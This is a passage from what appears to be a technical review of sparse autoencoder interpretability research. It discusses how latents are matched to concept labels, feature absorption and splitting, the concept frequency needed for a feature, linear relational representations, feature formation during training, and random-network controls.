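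The last column is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the threshold changes. The false-alarm rate is the share of tokens without the concept on which the latent is active. The area is the probability that the latent has a higher value on a random token with the concept than on a random token without it, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC normally uses the latent's full range of values, so it needs no threshold, but the scores in the table use only whether each latent is active.

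AUROC hardly penalises false alarms when a concept is rare. Latent D's 6,000 false alarms are 0.6% of the tokens without the concept, so its AUROC is almost the same as latent A's. Its F1 is less than a third of latent A's.

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 scores for this kind of problem by taking the correct labels for a unit of a network and either deleting half of them at random or adding as many wrong ones. A reliable score should fall in both cases. Precision failed to detect labels that were too broad, and recall failed to detect labels that were too narrow. (Their paper uses the two names the other way round.) AUROC also failed, mainly on rare concepts. F1, the correlation between the unit's values and the labels, and the area under the precision–recall curve all passed. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) uses the last of these for rare image categories.

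Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the scores on units with known functions, such as the output units of image classifiers. On a scale where 1 means every correct pairing outranks every wrong one, correlation reached 0.88 and F1 reached 0.81. They suggest that F1 did worse because it uses a threshold, which discards information about how active a unit is.

### Concepts split over several latents

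Feature splitting produces cases like latents B and C. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for latents in Gemma 2 that track the first letter of a word. In one dictionary they found two latents for L, one for the capital and one for the lower-case letter. A one-to-one match would give the concept "starts with L" a mediocre score, even though the two latents together cover it well.

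They detect such splits with a k-sparse probe, a classifier that may use only $k$ latents. If allowing one more latent raises F1 by more than 0.03, they count that latent as part of a split. They chose this cut-off by judgement after inspecting cases where real splits raised F1 by 0.05 to 0.1. *Tree SAE* (2026) uses the same test. It treats a latent as representing a first letter if its F1 is above 0.4, a much looser standard than the 0.8 in the invented example.

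Researchers also have to decide how to combine the latents in a group. If a group counts as active when any member is, adding latents can raise recall but never lower it. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead requires every member to be active, which helps when individual latents are too broad. In the paper's example, a latent that is active on both tigers and cars can still help to identify tigers if another latent in the group is active on tigers but not on cars.

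In the same example, the result depends on whether the search starts from the concept or the latent. Starting from "tiger" leads to this latent as one of those that cover the concept, while starting from the latent leads to "tiger or car". A one-to-one list made from the concepts may therefore differ from one made from the latents.

### Concepts absorbed by narrower latents

Feature absorption is harder to correct. The Gemma 2 latent for words that begin with S has an F1 of 0.81 even though it misses "short", which has its own latent. Chanin and colleagues found that the direction of the "short" latent includes a small part of the "starts with S" direction. The "short" latent is about five times as active as the general latent usually is, so it supplies about as much of that direction as the general latent usually does.

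They then set the "short" latent to zero, which reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter far more than zeroing any other latent did. Zeroing the "short" latent had little effect when they removed the S component from its direction beforehand. So the model still represented the first letter of "short", but a researcher who looked only at the S latent would miss it.

The autoencoder's penalty is lower when the general latent stays off. For example, suppose the directions for "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular, have length 1 and are both present at strength 1. Two separate latents incur a penalty of $2\lambda$. A single latent along the sum of the two directions, which has length $\sqrt{2}$, gives the same reconstruction with a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$.

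Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features. A general feature was present in 25% of inputs, and a specific feature was present in 5%, always together with the general one. After training, the latent for the general feature stayed at zero whenever the specific feature was present. It missed a fifth of its cases even though the data contained the general feature in a clean form. This gives a recall of 0.8 and an F1 of 0.89. When all four features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all of them.

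"A is for Absorption" measured absorption in real models by looking for words whose first letter a probe classified correctly while all the latents for that letter were at zero. It counted absorption when one other latent pointed partly along the probe's direction and affected the model's answer much more than the rest. Every autoencoder tested showed absorption, and larger and sparser dictionaries showed more of it. The count is probably too low because it leaves out cases where the general latent is only weakened or where several latents absorb the feature together.

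Matching the concept to a group of latents can recover the missing cases by adding the "short" latent and others like it. But if the group has to include a separate latent for each absorbed word, it starts to resemble a list of words, and its high score is weaker evidence that the dictionary has a latent for the general concept.

### Chance matches in a large search

A search through many latents can also find a match where none exists. Suppose a concept marks 10 of 1,000 sentences, and each latent is active on 10 sentences chosen at random. A given latent has about a 1 in 12,000 chance of being active on three or more of the concept's sentences. In a dictionary of 65,536 latents, about five would reach that overlap, each with an F1 of at least 0.3.

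More labels largely solve this problem. If the concept and each latent covered 1,000 of 1,000,000 tokens instead, the best of the 65,536 random latents would almost certainly score below 0.01. Scoring the chosen latent on new examples also helps, because a chance overlap is unlikely to recur.

Neither remedy helps when two concepts tend to occur together. In an image dictionary, the latent that best matched "sports ball" had its highest values on four tennis scenes, one of which showed no ball. Tennis and balls would also occur together in a new sample, so the latent could keep a good score without tracking the ball itself.

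### A test with edited images

That example comes from Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They trained autoencoders with 128 to 4,096 latents on the outputs of two image networks, CLIP and DINOv2. They used concepts that people had labelled: 312 bird attributes, such as "striped breast", and 80 kinds of object in everyday photographs. The labels don't come from the networks' training images, so the study tests the matching method rather than which concepts in the training data get features.

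For one-to-one matching, Klotz and colleagues take the latent with the highest F1. For group matching, they build up a set of latents:

1. Find the latent that best matches the images with the attribute, using a version of F1 that gives more weight to precision.
2. Set aside the images on which this latent is active.
3. Find the latent that best matches the remaining images with the attribute, and add it to the group.
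4. Stop when another latent no longer raises the group's F1, or when the group has three latents.

A group of latents counts as active if any latent in it is active. This rule suits a concept divided into separate cases. It doesn't suit one of the paper's own examples, a striped belly represented by one latent for stripes and another for bellies, because that concept would need both latents to be active at once.

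Group matching scored higher than one-to-one matching for all four types of autoencoder. When Klotz and colleagues allowed up to 20 latents per group, half of the bird attributes needed no more than five. Choosing latents that complement one another was important. For one type of autoencoder trained on the everyday photographs, they compared groups of up to ten latents with the ten latents that had the best individual scores. The F1 gains over an untrained autoencoder were:

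| Latents in the dictionary | Built step by step | Ten best individual latents |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| 2,048 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

They subtract the untrained autoencoder's score because it also rises by chance with dictionary size. Even after group matching, all the autoencoders scored well below probes trained on the same labels, so the networks' outputs contained information about these concepts that the matched latents did not capture.

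To separate concepts that often appear together, such as balls and tennis, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of images that differ in one respect. In 2,933 pairs of bird pictures, one attribute changes, such as a solid or spotted breast. In 2,534 pairs of photographs, one kind of object is present or missing. A group of latents that tracks the attribute should switch on when it appears and off when it disappears. Their score for this switching was near zero for untrained autoencoders and clearly positive for trained ones.

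Dictionaries that matched the labels better did not always respond better to the edits. For one type of autoencoder on the bird pictures, the matching score kept rising up to 2,048 latents, while the response to edits peaked at a small dictionary size and then fell sharply. Across dictionaries, the two scores rose together for birds. For everyday photographs, they were almost unrelated under group matching and negatively related under one-to-one matching. Some of the extra matches in large dictionaries therefore seem to come from things that appear alongside the concept.

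The edits also affected latents for attributes that should have stayed the same. Groups matched to these attributes switched on or off in 21% of cases for birds and 12% for everyday photographs. Klotz and colleagues consider these rates low, but 21% is a substantial error if the aim is to isolate one attribute. Some of the error may come from the pictures, since people rejected about 11% of the bird pairs they checked blind, all of which had passed the automatic filter.

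### Parts of speech in a language model

Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, matched latents to parts of speech, using a corpus in which linguists had labelled each word with one of 17 tags, such as noun, verb or determiner. They ran the text through Llama 3 8B and a dictionary of 131,072 latents, and trained a classifier for each tag. They then ranked the latents by their weight in the classifier and added them to a set in that order until at least one latent in the set was active on each of 95% of the words with that tag.

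No tag corresponded to a single latent. Coordinating conjunctions, such as "and", needed about four latents, nouns 34, proper nouns 60 and adjectives about 80. The 17 groups contained 498 latents, 12% of which belonged to more than one group. Closed classes like conjunctions may need fewer latents because they have few words, so a small group doesn't necessarily indicate a more abstract feature.

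The groups were active on nearly all the words with their tag, but also on many words without it. On simple test sentences such as "I see the dog", recall averaged 0.94 and precision 0.19, for an F1 of 0.32. Precision was low partly because the selection rule rewards a group for covering its tag and does not penalise it for being active elsewhere. Some latents also responded to the first word of a sentence, whatever its tag.

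A classifier that could weigh the same 498 latents against one another tagged 87% of words correctly, compared with 88% when it used the whole dictionary. With 498 latents chosen at random from outside the groups, accuracy fell to 24%. The groups therefore contain most of the information about grammar, but whether any one latent in a group is active poorly predicts a word's tag.

Some of this success comes from recognising particular words. When Bondielli and colleagues gave every word a random tag and trained new classifiers, accuracy was still 54%. The gap between 54% and 88% is better evidence of grammatical information than the 88% alone.

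*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) started from latents instead of concepts, looking at those active on a large share of tokens. For many of these latents in the early layers of Gemma 2, a token's broad word class predicted whether the latent was active, with an AUROC of about 0.8. So some individual latents follow broad grammatical classes fairly well, even though matching the finer tags in Llama required groups of latents.

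### Labels or machine-written descriptions

A researcher can also look through the descriptions a language model has written for the latents and pick one that names the concept. This takes far less work than using labels to search for the best latent, and it can find concepts that nobody listed in advance.

Wu and colleagues tested how well descriptions of latents identify the right latent for a concept. They took 500 descriptions from each of several Gemma 2 dictionaries and had a language model write passages that expressed each described concept. The test also included passages that used a related word in a different sense. The latent that best separated a set of labelled examples did clearly better than the latent that originally had the description.

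This result is striking because the concepts came from the latents' own descriptions, so the original latents should have been hard to beat if those descriptions were accurate. On the same benchmark, *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.911 for latents chosen with labels and at least 0.94 for probes, in one layer of the smaller Gemma 2 model. Even the best single latent therefore detected concepts slightly less well than a probe, though these scores come from short synthetic passages in which the concept is much more common than in a corpus.

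Descriptions tend not to reflect failures of recall. The describing model is usually given the passages where a latent is most active. The description "words that begin with S" fits those passages well, but they don't show that the latent stays at zero on "short". Auto-interpretability scores may not reveal the problem either if half of their test passages also have very high activations. Oikarinen and colleagues found that even correlation often failed to detect overly broad labels with this kind of sample.

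Matching on labels finds such gaps, but only for concepts on the list, and mistakes in the labels make the scores less accurate. Klotz and colleagues found latents that were active on orange birds but scored badly for "orange upperparts" because the orange was on the birds' undersides. A description could have said "orange birds". They also found a visibly striped bird that lacked the label for stripes, so a correct response from the latent counted as an error.

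Both kinds of score vary from run to run. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scored the same dictionary five times with different random seeds. Auto-interpretability scores from two single runs had to differ by at least 0.016 for the difference to be reliable. For the accuracy of the best single latent on a small set of labelled tasks, this threshold was 0.035. A version with 113 tasks lowered it to 0.004, so testing a broad set of concepts makes comparisons between dictionaries much more reliable.

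### Latents trained to match an ontology

Another approach is to train the latents to match the concepts from the start. In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) did this for GPT-2, using six relations between people and facts, such as a person's birth city or university. They trained GPT-2 on questions about 1,000 invented people, froze it, and trained an autoencoder with 10,000 ordinary latents and one reserved latent for each relation.

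After the autoencoder had learned to rebuild activations in the usual way, Yang and colleagues added three terms to its loss. The first rewards the correct reserved latent for being the most active, the second discourages the ordinary latents from carrying the same information, and the third trains the reserved latents to help predict the answer to the question.

To test the result, they turned off the latent for the relation in the question and turned on another. At the best setting, GPT-2 switched to the answer for the new relation 94.8% of the time. An ordinary autoencoder scored 0.000 for all six relations on the mutual information gap, which measures how much more information the best latent carries about a concept than the second-best. A score of zero means that no single latent stood out, though some latents may still have carried the information.

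*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) found a smaller difference in six models that read sentences such as "the actor will see the chef". Each concept paired a word with its position, such as "actor" as the subject. Ordinary autoencoders scored 73–98% on a measure equivalent to AUROC, and autoencoders trained with labels scored 97–100%. These results are only loosely comparable with those of Yang and colleagues, because a latent can have a high AUROC even when a second latent is just as good.

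Reserved latents are trained to cover particular concepts, so their coverage is not a discovery about the model. Yang and colleagues say their results show that the information is available in GPT-2's activations, but that the one-to-one arrangement comes from the labels. A reserved latent therefore needs a control similar to the one used for a probe. Training the reserved latents on randomly assigned relations would show how much of the match the extra loss terms can produce on their own.

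## How often a concept must appear in the data to get a feature

Some concepts in an inventory have no latent of their own even after careful matching, perhaps because the text mentions them too rarely. Templeton and colleagues tested this explanation with their three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet.

### A search for missing concepts

They looked for a latent for each concept in three steps:

1. Give the model a phrase that ends with the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and record which latents are active on the last token.
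2. Take the five latents with the highest values and have Claude 3 Sonnet describe what each one responds to.
3. Have a person decide whether any description names the concept, or part of it, as the most important thing the latent responds to.

A description of mid-20th-century physicists "such as Richard Feynman" would fail this test, while "especially Richard Feynman" would just pass.

Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them. But even in the largest dictionary, researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. The same dictionary had eleven latents for aspects of San Francisco, while the smallest dictionary had one latent for the city.

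A missing latent doesn't mean the model lacks information about the concept. Templeton and colleagues point out that two broader latents, such as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state", could together specify New York City. The search may also have missed some latents, because it covered only five per concept and relied on machine-written descriptions, which Wu and colleagues found to be a worse guide than labelled examples.

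### The 50% threshold

Templeton and colleagues examined which concepts get a latent, using 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose words with one main meaning and a wide range of frequencies, and counted how often each word appeared in text resembling the autoencoders' training data. The counts contain some errors. For example, the count for the metal "lead" includes uses of the common verb.

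The chance that an element had a latent rose gradually with how often the text mentioned it, along an S-shaped curve from near zero for rarely mentioned elements to near one for often mentioned ones. In all three dictionaries, the chance passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live latents, meaning those active at least once in a sample of ten million tokens.

| Dictionary | Share of latents that are live | Live latents | One divided by live latents | Mentions per billion tokens |
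|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 98% | 1.0 million | 1 in 1.0 million | 970 |
| 4 million | 65% | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million | 370 |
| 34 million | 35% | 12 million | 1 in 12 million | 83 |

A concept that appears once in a billion tokens is 83 times rarer than the last figure. A dictionary would need about a billion live latents to have an even chance of containing one for it. If only 35% of its latents were live, as in the largest dictionary, it would need about 2.9 billion in total. It would probably need more training text as well. If an autoencoder needs a fixed number of examples to learn a concept, learning one that is 83 times rarer would take 83 times as much text.

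The number of live latents is less certain for the largest dictionary than for the other two, because some latents that appear dead may represent rare concepts. A concept at the threshold of 1 in 12 million would appear an average of 0.83 times in the ten-million-token sample, so a latent that responded only to that concept would have about a 43% chance of staying inactive and being counted as dead.

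Templeton and colleagues suggest that the threshold may be connected to Zipf's law, under which the $n$th most common item appears about $1/n$ as often as the most common one. If a dictionary with $N$ live latents covered the $N$ most common concepts, its rarest concept would have a frequency proportional to $1/N$. This would explain why the threshold halves when the number of live latents doubles, but not why it is so close to $1/N$.

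### Model or autoencoder

Templeton and colleagues trained their autoencoders on a mixture of text very similar to Claude 3 Sonnet's training data, so a chemical element that was rare in one was usually rare in both. When they found no feature for a rare element, they could not tell whether the model had never formed one or the autoencoder had missed it.

The autoencoder's loss is an average over tokens, so training can favour leaving out rare concepts. As an invented example, suppose a dictionary has one spare latent. Using it for a borough that appears once in 12 million tokens might lower the loss by 1 at each mention, which lowers the average by about 0.00000008. Using it to split an existing latent for something that appears once in a thousand tokens might lower the loss by only 0.0001 each time, but this lowers the average by 0.0000001, which is slightly more, so training would favour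 the split. This could explain why San Francisco had eleven latents while some London boroughs had none.

All three dictionaries describe the same model, Claude 3 Sonnet, yet the threshold fell by a factor of about twelve from the smallest to the largest. The model's training data cannot explain that change, so the thresholds in at least the two smaller dictionaries must come from the autoencoder. The model may have a limit of its own, but it would have to be lower than those two thresholds.

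Other work also suggests that autoencoders handle common material better. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports that they reconstruct activations more accurately, and with fewer active latents, for short token sequences that occur often. In artificial data where researchers know all the true features, autoencoders tend to recover only the frequent ones. Results from language models still don't show whether the effect comes from the autoencoder's training data or the model's, since the model was also trained on the common sequences more often. To separate the two influences, researchers would need to train an autoencoder on text in which the concepts have different frequencies from those in the model's training data.

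### Linear relations without an autoencoder

Another way around the problem is to measure the model without a dictionary. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) did this for factual relations, such as the one that links a musician to an instrument. When a model completes "Miles Davis plays the", many layers of computation turn the activation for "Miles Davis", $s$, into the final activation from which it predicts "trumpet", $o$. For some relations, a much simpler formula approximates all of this:

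$$o \approx \beta W s + b$$

The matrix $W$ describes how $o$ changes when $s$ changes slightly, averaged over eight examples of the relation. The vector $b$ is constant, and the number $\beta$ corrects the scale. If the same $W$ and $b$ work for nearly every musician, the model represents the relation linearly.

Researchers score the formula in two ways. *Faithfulness* is the share of subjects for which it predicts the same next token as the model. *Causality* is the share of attempts in which editing $s$ with the formula makes the model give another answer from the relation, such as "guitar". Merullo and colleagues prefer causality because a model early in training may predict the same token for almost everything, which makes high faithfulness easy.

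The study tested 25 relations but dropped one from the analysis because 74% of its answers were Antarctica. For two sizes of OLMo, it counted every training sequence in which a subject and its object appeared together, up to each of eight checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). For GPT-J, it had only counts for whole documents.

The average number of co-occurrences in a relation had a correlation of 0.82 with causality. The correlations were weaker for the frequency of the subjects alone (0.66) and the objects alone (0.59). Causality was consistently above 0.9 once the average passed a threshold:

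| Model | Parameters | Average co-occurrences per pair |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 7 billion | about 1,000 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | about 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | 1 billion | about 4,000 |

Some relations below the threshold were also linear, so passing it is not necessary. The larger models needed fewer examples, but three models are too few to establish that model size has an effect.

These thresholds applied at every checkpoint, so the number of times the pairs had appeared so far mattered, rather than their share of the text. OLMo-7B had read about 2 trillion tokens by the last checkpoint, so 1,000 co-occurrences amount to one in 2 billion tokens, far rarer than the 1 in 12 million at which Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary had an even chance of including a concept. The two figures describe different things in different models, and a pair of names is rarer than either name alone. Still,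 the gap suggests that a model can represent information linearly at frequencies where an autoencoder would be unlikely to give it a latent.

### What the correlation leaves open

Merullo and colleagues resolve part of the confound. They trained no dictionary, so a shortage of latents cannot explain why common relations look more linear than rare ones. But a linear relation maps one activation to another and is not a feature for a single concept. The thresholds are also averages over many pairs, so a few very common pairs could raise the average for a relation whose pairs are mostly rare.

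A model can also correctly answer questions about facts it doesn't represent this way. OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time when the prompt included five examples, but causality for this relation was only 44%. On average, each star and its constellation appeared together about 21 times in the training data.

Frequency and linearity are linked closely enough that Merullo and colleagues could train a program to estimate how often a name appears in a corpus from how well the linear formula works for it. For objects of relations the program had not seen, about 70% of its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count. A version given only the model's accuracy and confidence did little better than guessing the average.

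A program trained on OLMo to estimate how often an object appears in a model's training data also worked on GPT-J, which had different training data. Its estimates were within a factor of ten for 65% of objects, compared with 31% for guessing the average. For a program trained on GPT-J and tested on OLMo, the figures were 49% and 41%. Some estimates were far off. Princess Diana appears 27,094 times in GPT-J's training data, but the program estimated 5,826 from the fact that she is Prince William's mother and 131 from the fact that she is Prince Harry's mother. Estimates of how often a subject and object appear together were barely better than guessing the average, even though this count correlates more strongly with linearity than the object's count does.

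Merullo and colleagues make no causal claim, because testing one would mean retraining models on altered data. Common pairs also tend to appear in more varied sentences, for instance, and that variety might matter more than the number of repetitions. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment in which researchers varied how often the training text showed verbs agreeing with their subjects. How well the model followed the agreement rule depended on both the absolute and the relative frequency of these examples. This experiment provides causal evidence about the model's behaviour, but not about its features.

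### Follow-ups from 2026

In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on a newer model, OLMo 3 7B, with 28 relations. They also tested another explanation, that a relation is linear when the answer is already prominent in the model's activation for the subject.

To measure prominence, they used the prompt "{} is known for", filled in with the subject's name. They estimated how changes in the subject's activation affect the model's next token, averaging over other entities of the same type, such as other countries. They then used this average to rank all possible next tokens for the subject, and checked how high the model's answer to the relation ranked. For example, if "Paris" ranks high for France, the capital is prominent even though the prompt isn't about capitals.

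| Measure | Correlation with faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Frequency of the subject | 0.14 |
| Co-occurrence of subject and object | 0.46 |
| Frequency of the object | 0.57 |
| Prominence of the answer | 0.74 |

The correlation of 0.46 for co-occurrence is well below the earlier 0.82, but the two are not directly comparable because Rohweder and colleagues used faithfulness rather than causality, correlated ranks rather than values, and counted names in whole documents. With so few relations, a correlation can also change a lot when the scores of one or two are wrong. Two relations whose answers are years at first received perfect scores by mistake, because the program compared only the space before each year. Uncorrected, this error would have reduced the correlation for prominence from 0.74 to 0.42.

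Prominence and frequency may also be parts of the same explanation, since "Paris" could become prominent by appearing with "France" many times in the training data. One small test supports a role for frequency within a single relation. Rohweder and colleagues tested 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city and for which the model itself gave the correct capital. The linear formula gave the right capital for 7 of the 9 countries in the original dataset but only 5 of the 13 they had added, which appear less often in text. It gave Paris for both Ivory Coast and Morocco.

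Linearity also predicts what a model can learn next, and frequency doesn't fully account for this. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) replaced the answers of known relations with arbitrary words, such as "crab" for Europe and "zebra" for Asia. They trained models to answer "crab" for Paris, then tested whether the models also answered "crab" for Munich. Across 70 relations, the accuracy of a linear probe on the original relation correlated with success on new subjects at 0.87 to 0.92, depending on the model. The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after they controlled for subject frequency, the model's accuracy on the original relation, and the numbers of subjects and answers. However, they did not control for co-occurrence, which Merullo and colleagues found to be the better predictor.

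Frequency seems to matter less for abstract concepts, or is at least harder to measure for them. Merullo and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.42 for eight commonsense relations, such as the outside colour of a fruit. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) found no correlation between how often a concept's name appears and when in training models acquired the concept. Its concepts were criteria for judging text, such as "active voice", and most sentences in the active voice don't contain that term.

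Frequent exposure doesn't guarantee lasting knowledge. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) examined models that were given new documents after they had finished training. How often an entity appeared was the strongest predictor of whether a model learned the updated facts about it, and the models learned none of the updated facts about some rare entities. But even for common entities, the models improved briefly and then got worse.

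### When features appear during training

If a relation becomes linear after a certain number of examples, common relations should become linear earlier in training. With OLMo-7B's threshold of 1,000 co-occurrences, pairs that appear together once in 100 million tokens would reach it after 100 billion tokens. Pairs that appear together once in a billion tokens would take a trillion, and pairs that appear together once in 10 billion would not reach it within the 2 trillion tokens that Merullo and colleagues examined.

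Studies of training checkpoints show when features form, but they generally don't count how often the matching concepts appear in the corpus. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2026) found in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* that most features begin to form around the same point in training, and that more complex features form later.

In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) trained separate autoencoders at seven checkpoints of two small Pythia models. They matched latents between checkpoints if their activity had a correlation of at least 0.5. The rate of new latents fell about 40-fold within the first 1% of training. In the smaller model, 43% of the latents whose activity was most broadly spread after 1,000 steps lasted until the end of training, compared with 0.6% of those whose activity was least spread.

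Stecher and colleagues suggest that broad features survive because more of the training text strengthens them. This would fit an effect of frequency, but their method covers only very common features. They counted a latent as alive only if it was active on at least 0.5% of tokens, so a latent for a chemical element or a London borough would almost never qualify. Narrow latents may also seem to disappear more often because they have fewer active tokens to use for matching.

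*Sparse CLIP* (2026) describes an image-and-text model whose own units are sparse enough to interpret directly, without a separate autoencoder. After 1% of training, most units responded to both images and text, but some later changed their meaning completely. The feature that represents a concept early in training may therefore not represent it in the finished model.

### From particular words to general features

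*Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) follows latents through training by initializing each checkpoint's autoencoder from the previous checkpoint's. It distinguishes token-level features, which respond mainly to one token such as "century", from concept-level features, which respond to a group of related tokens. One concept-level feature, for user authentication, responds to both "authentication" and the code "getRole()".

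To measure how far a feature had formed, they took the 25 tokens on which it was most active at the end of training, each in its context, and went back to see how similar the model's activations for them had been at earlier checkpoints:

$$M_i(t) = \text{average similarity of the 25 activations at step } t \;-\; \text{average similarity of random activations}$$

Token-level features scored high before the model had learned anything. This is expected, because even an untrained network starts from the same vector each time it processes the same token. Concept-level features started low, rose gradually and then levelled off. Xu and colleagues chose the tokens at the end of training, so the measure cannot detect features that formed and later disappeared.

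Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, compared checkpoints with a crosscoder, an autoencoder that learns one set of latents for several checkpoints at once. For checkpoint $c$, with activation $x^c$, it computes

$$z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c e_i^c \cdot x^c + b_i\Big), \qquad \hat{x}^c = a^c + \sum_i z_i d_i^c$$

where $a^c$ is a constant offset. Each latent has a single value $z_i$ but a separate direction $d_i^c$ for each checkpoint, so researchers can follow it through training without having to match it afterwards.

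They then estimated how much each latent helps a model choose the right verb form, as in "the dogs bark" rather than "the dogs barks". For each latent, they divided its effect at one checkpoint by the total of its effects at all three. These are some of the results for Pythia-1B after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens:

| What the latent responds to | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
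|---|---|---|---|
| The ending "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The latents that mattered early in training mostly responded to particular tokens, while later ones responded to grammatical groups. This change continued after the model's accuracy had levelled off above 90%, so testing behaviour alone would have missed it. People labelled only a small number of latents, by reading examples, and the effects are approximations.

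The preposition latent is hard to explain by frequency alone. Words like "of" and "in" are among the most common in English, and Pythia would have read them millions of times in its first billion tokens. Yet the latent for prepositions as a group had almost no effect until much later. Seeing many examples of a category's members doesn't seem to give a model a feature for the category straight away.

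Bayazit and colleagues found a similar change in BLOOM, a multilingual model. After 6 billion tokens, it had a latent that responded to main verbs only in English. Other latents responded across languages, including one for "boss" that also responded to "jefe" in Spanish and "chefe" in Portuguese. By the end of training, English, French, Spanish and Portuguese shared more of the latents that help with agreement. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer with them, and most of the latents Hindi shared responded to punctuation or brackets. Differences in grammar, script or the amount of training text could contribute to this gap.

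## Whether a feature belongs to the model, the text or the autoencoder

Bayazit and colleagues used the same text for every checkpoint when they followed the preposition latent through training, so the change in its effect probably comes from the model. Most matches between latents and concepts come from a single finished model, and the text could explain them instead. Because topics are sparse in text, an autoencoder could find a latent for law even in sums of random word vectors. If any network's activations would inherit this sparsity from its input, such a latent is little evidence of what the model learned.

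The online essay *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features ...* illustrates the worry with a thought experiment. Suppose a company trains a language model on a corpus without Wikipedia, and researchers then train an autoencoder on the model's activations for text that includes Wikipedia. The autoencoder would probably gain a latent for Wikipedia's citation format, because that would help it rebuild the activations. By the essay's reasoning, this latent would not be a feature of the model, because the format was absent from the model's training data and nothing in training would have led the model to reserve a direction for it. Training the autoencoder on the model's own corpus would not fully solve the problem, since a concept can be common there even if the model doesn't use it.

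A latent can also come from the autoencoder. What the autoencoder learns depends on its random starting weights, the size of its dictionary and the text that researchers feed through the model. To find out where latents come from, researchers change one of these factors and keep the others the same.

### Random networks in place of trained ones

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, removed what the model had learned and checked whether the latents still looked good. They trained autoencoders on five versions of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters:

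| Version | Weights | Vector for each input token |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Step 0 | Values before training | Values before training |
| Fully randomised | Random, with the mean and variance of the learned weights | Random but fixed |
| Randomised except for token vectors | Random, as above | Learned |
| Noise control | Learned | New random vector at every occurrence |

The random versions serve as null models, comparison systems that cannot have learned the thing being tested. A language model described 100 randomly chosen latents from each autoencoder, and Heap and colleagues scored the descriptions with fuzzing, the test that uses marked tokens.

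In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. The random versions did relatively worse in the smallest models. This fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, who found that such scores separated trained from random single-layer networks. Reconstruction measures were often similar too. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024), autoencoders explained an average of 75% of the variance for the trained Pythia-70M and 71% for a version with random weights but learned token vectors.

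The noise control keeps the learned weights of every layer and removes only the link between a token and its vector, yet it scored far worse than networks that had learned nothing. This suggests that a good score in these tests depended mainly on each token always entering the network as the same vector.

The latents fit this explanation. In a network still at its starting weights, one latent responded to "trainers" whether the word meant sports shoes, tennis coaches or equipment for practising a task. In a fully randomised network, another responded to "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. Latents like these are easy to describe and would match an inventory of words almost perfectly.

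### How sparsity passes through random weights

A linear layer changes the directions of features but not their strengths. If an input vector is a sparse sum of directions plus noise, $x = \sum_i z_i d_i + \varepsilon$, then multiplying it by any weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = \sum_i z_i\,(W d_i) + W\varepsilon$$

The strengths $z_i$ are unchanged and most are still zero, so an autoencoder trained on the output can look for the same pattern along the new directions $W d_i$, whether $W$ is learned or random. This extends the earlier argument about sums of random word vectors to the layers of a network.

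Real networks also contain nonlinear functions such as ReLU, which may themselves create sparsity. Heap and colleagues passed artificial data made of sparse features, and Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance, through a small random network with a ReLU layer. Before the data entered the network, an autoencoder could represent the sparse data with far fewer active latents than the noise. Afterwards the difference was much smaller, which suggests the network had given even the noise some sparse structure. Heap and colleagues leave open whether random language models mainly preserve the sparsity of text or add to it.

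### What training adds

Similar average scores can hide different kinds of latents. Heap and colleagues therefore measured how widely each latent's activity spreads over different tokens. Let $p_{it}$ be the share of latent $i$'s total activity that falls on token $t$, in the passages where the latent is most active. The token entropy is

$$H_i = -\sum_t p_{it} \log_2 p_{it}$$

A latent that responds only to "small" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits.

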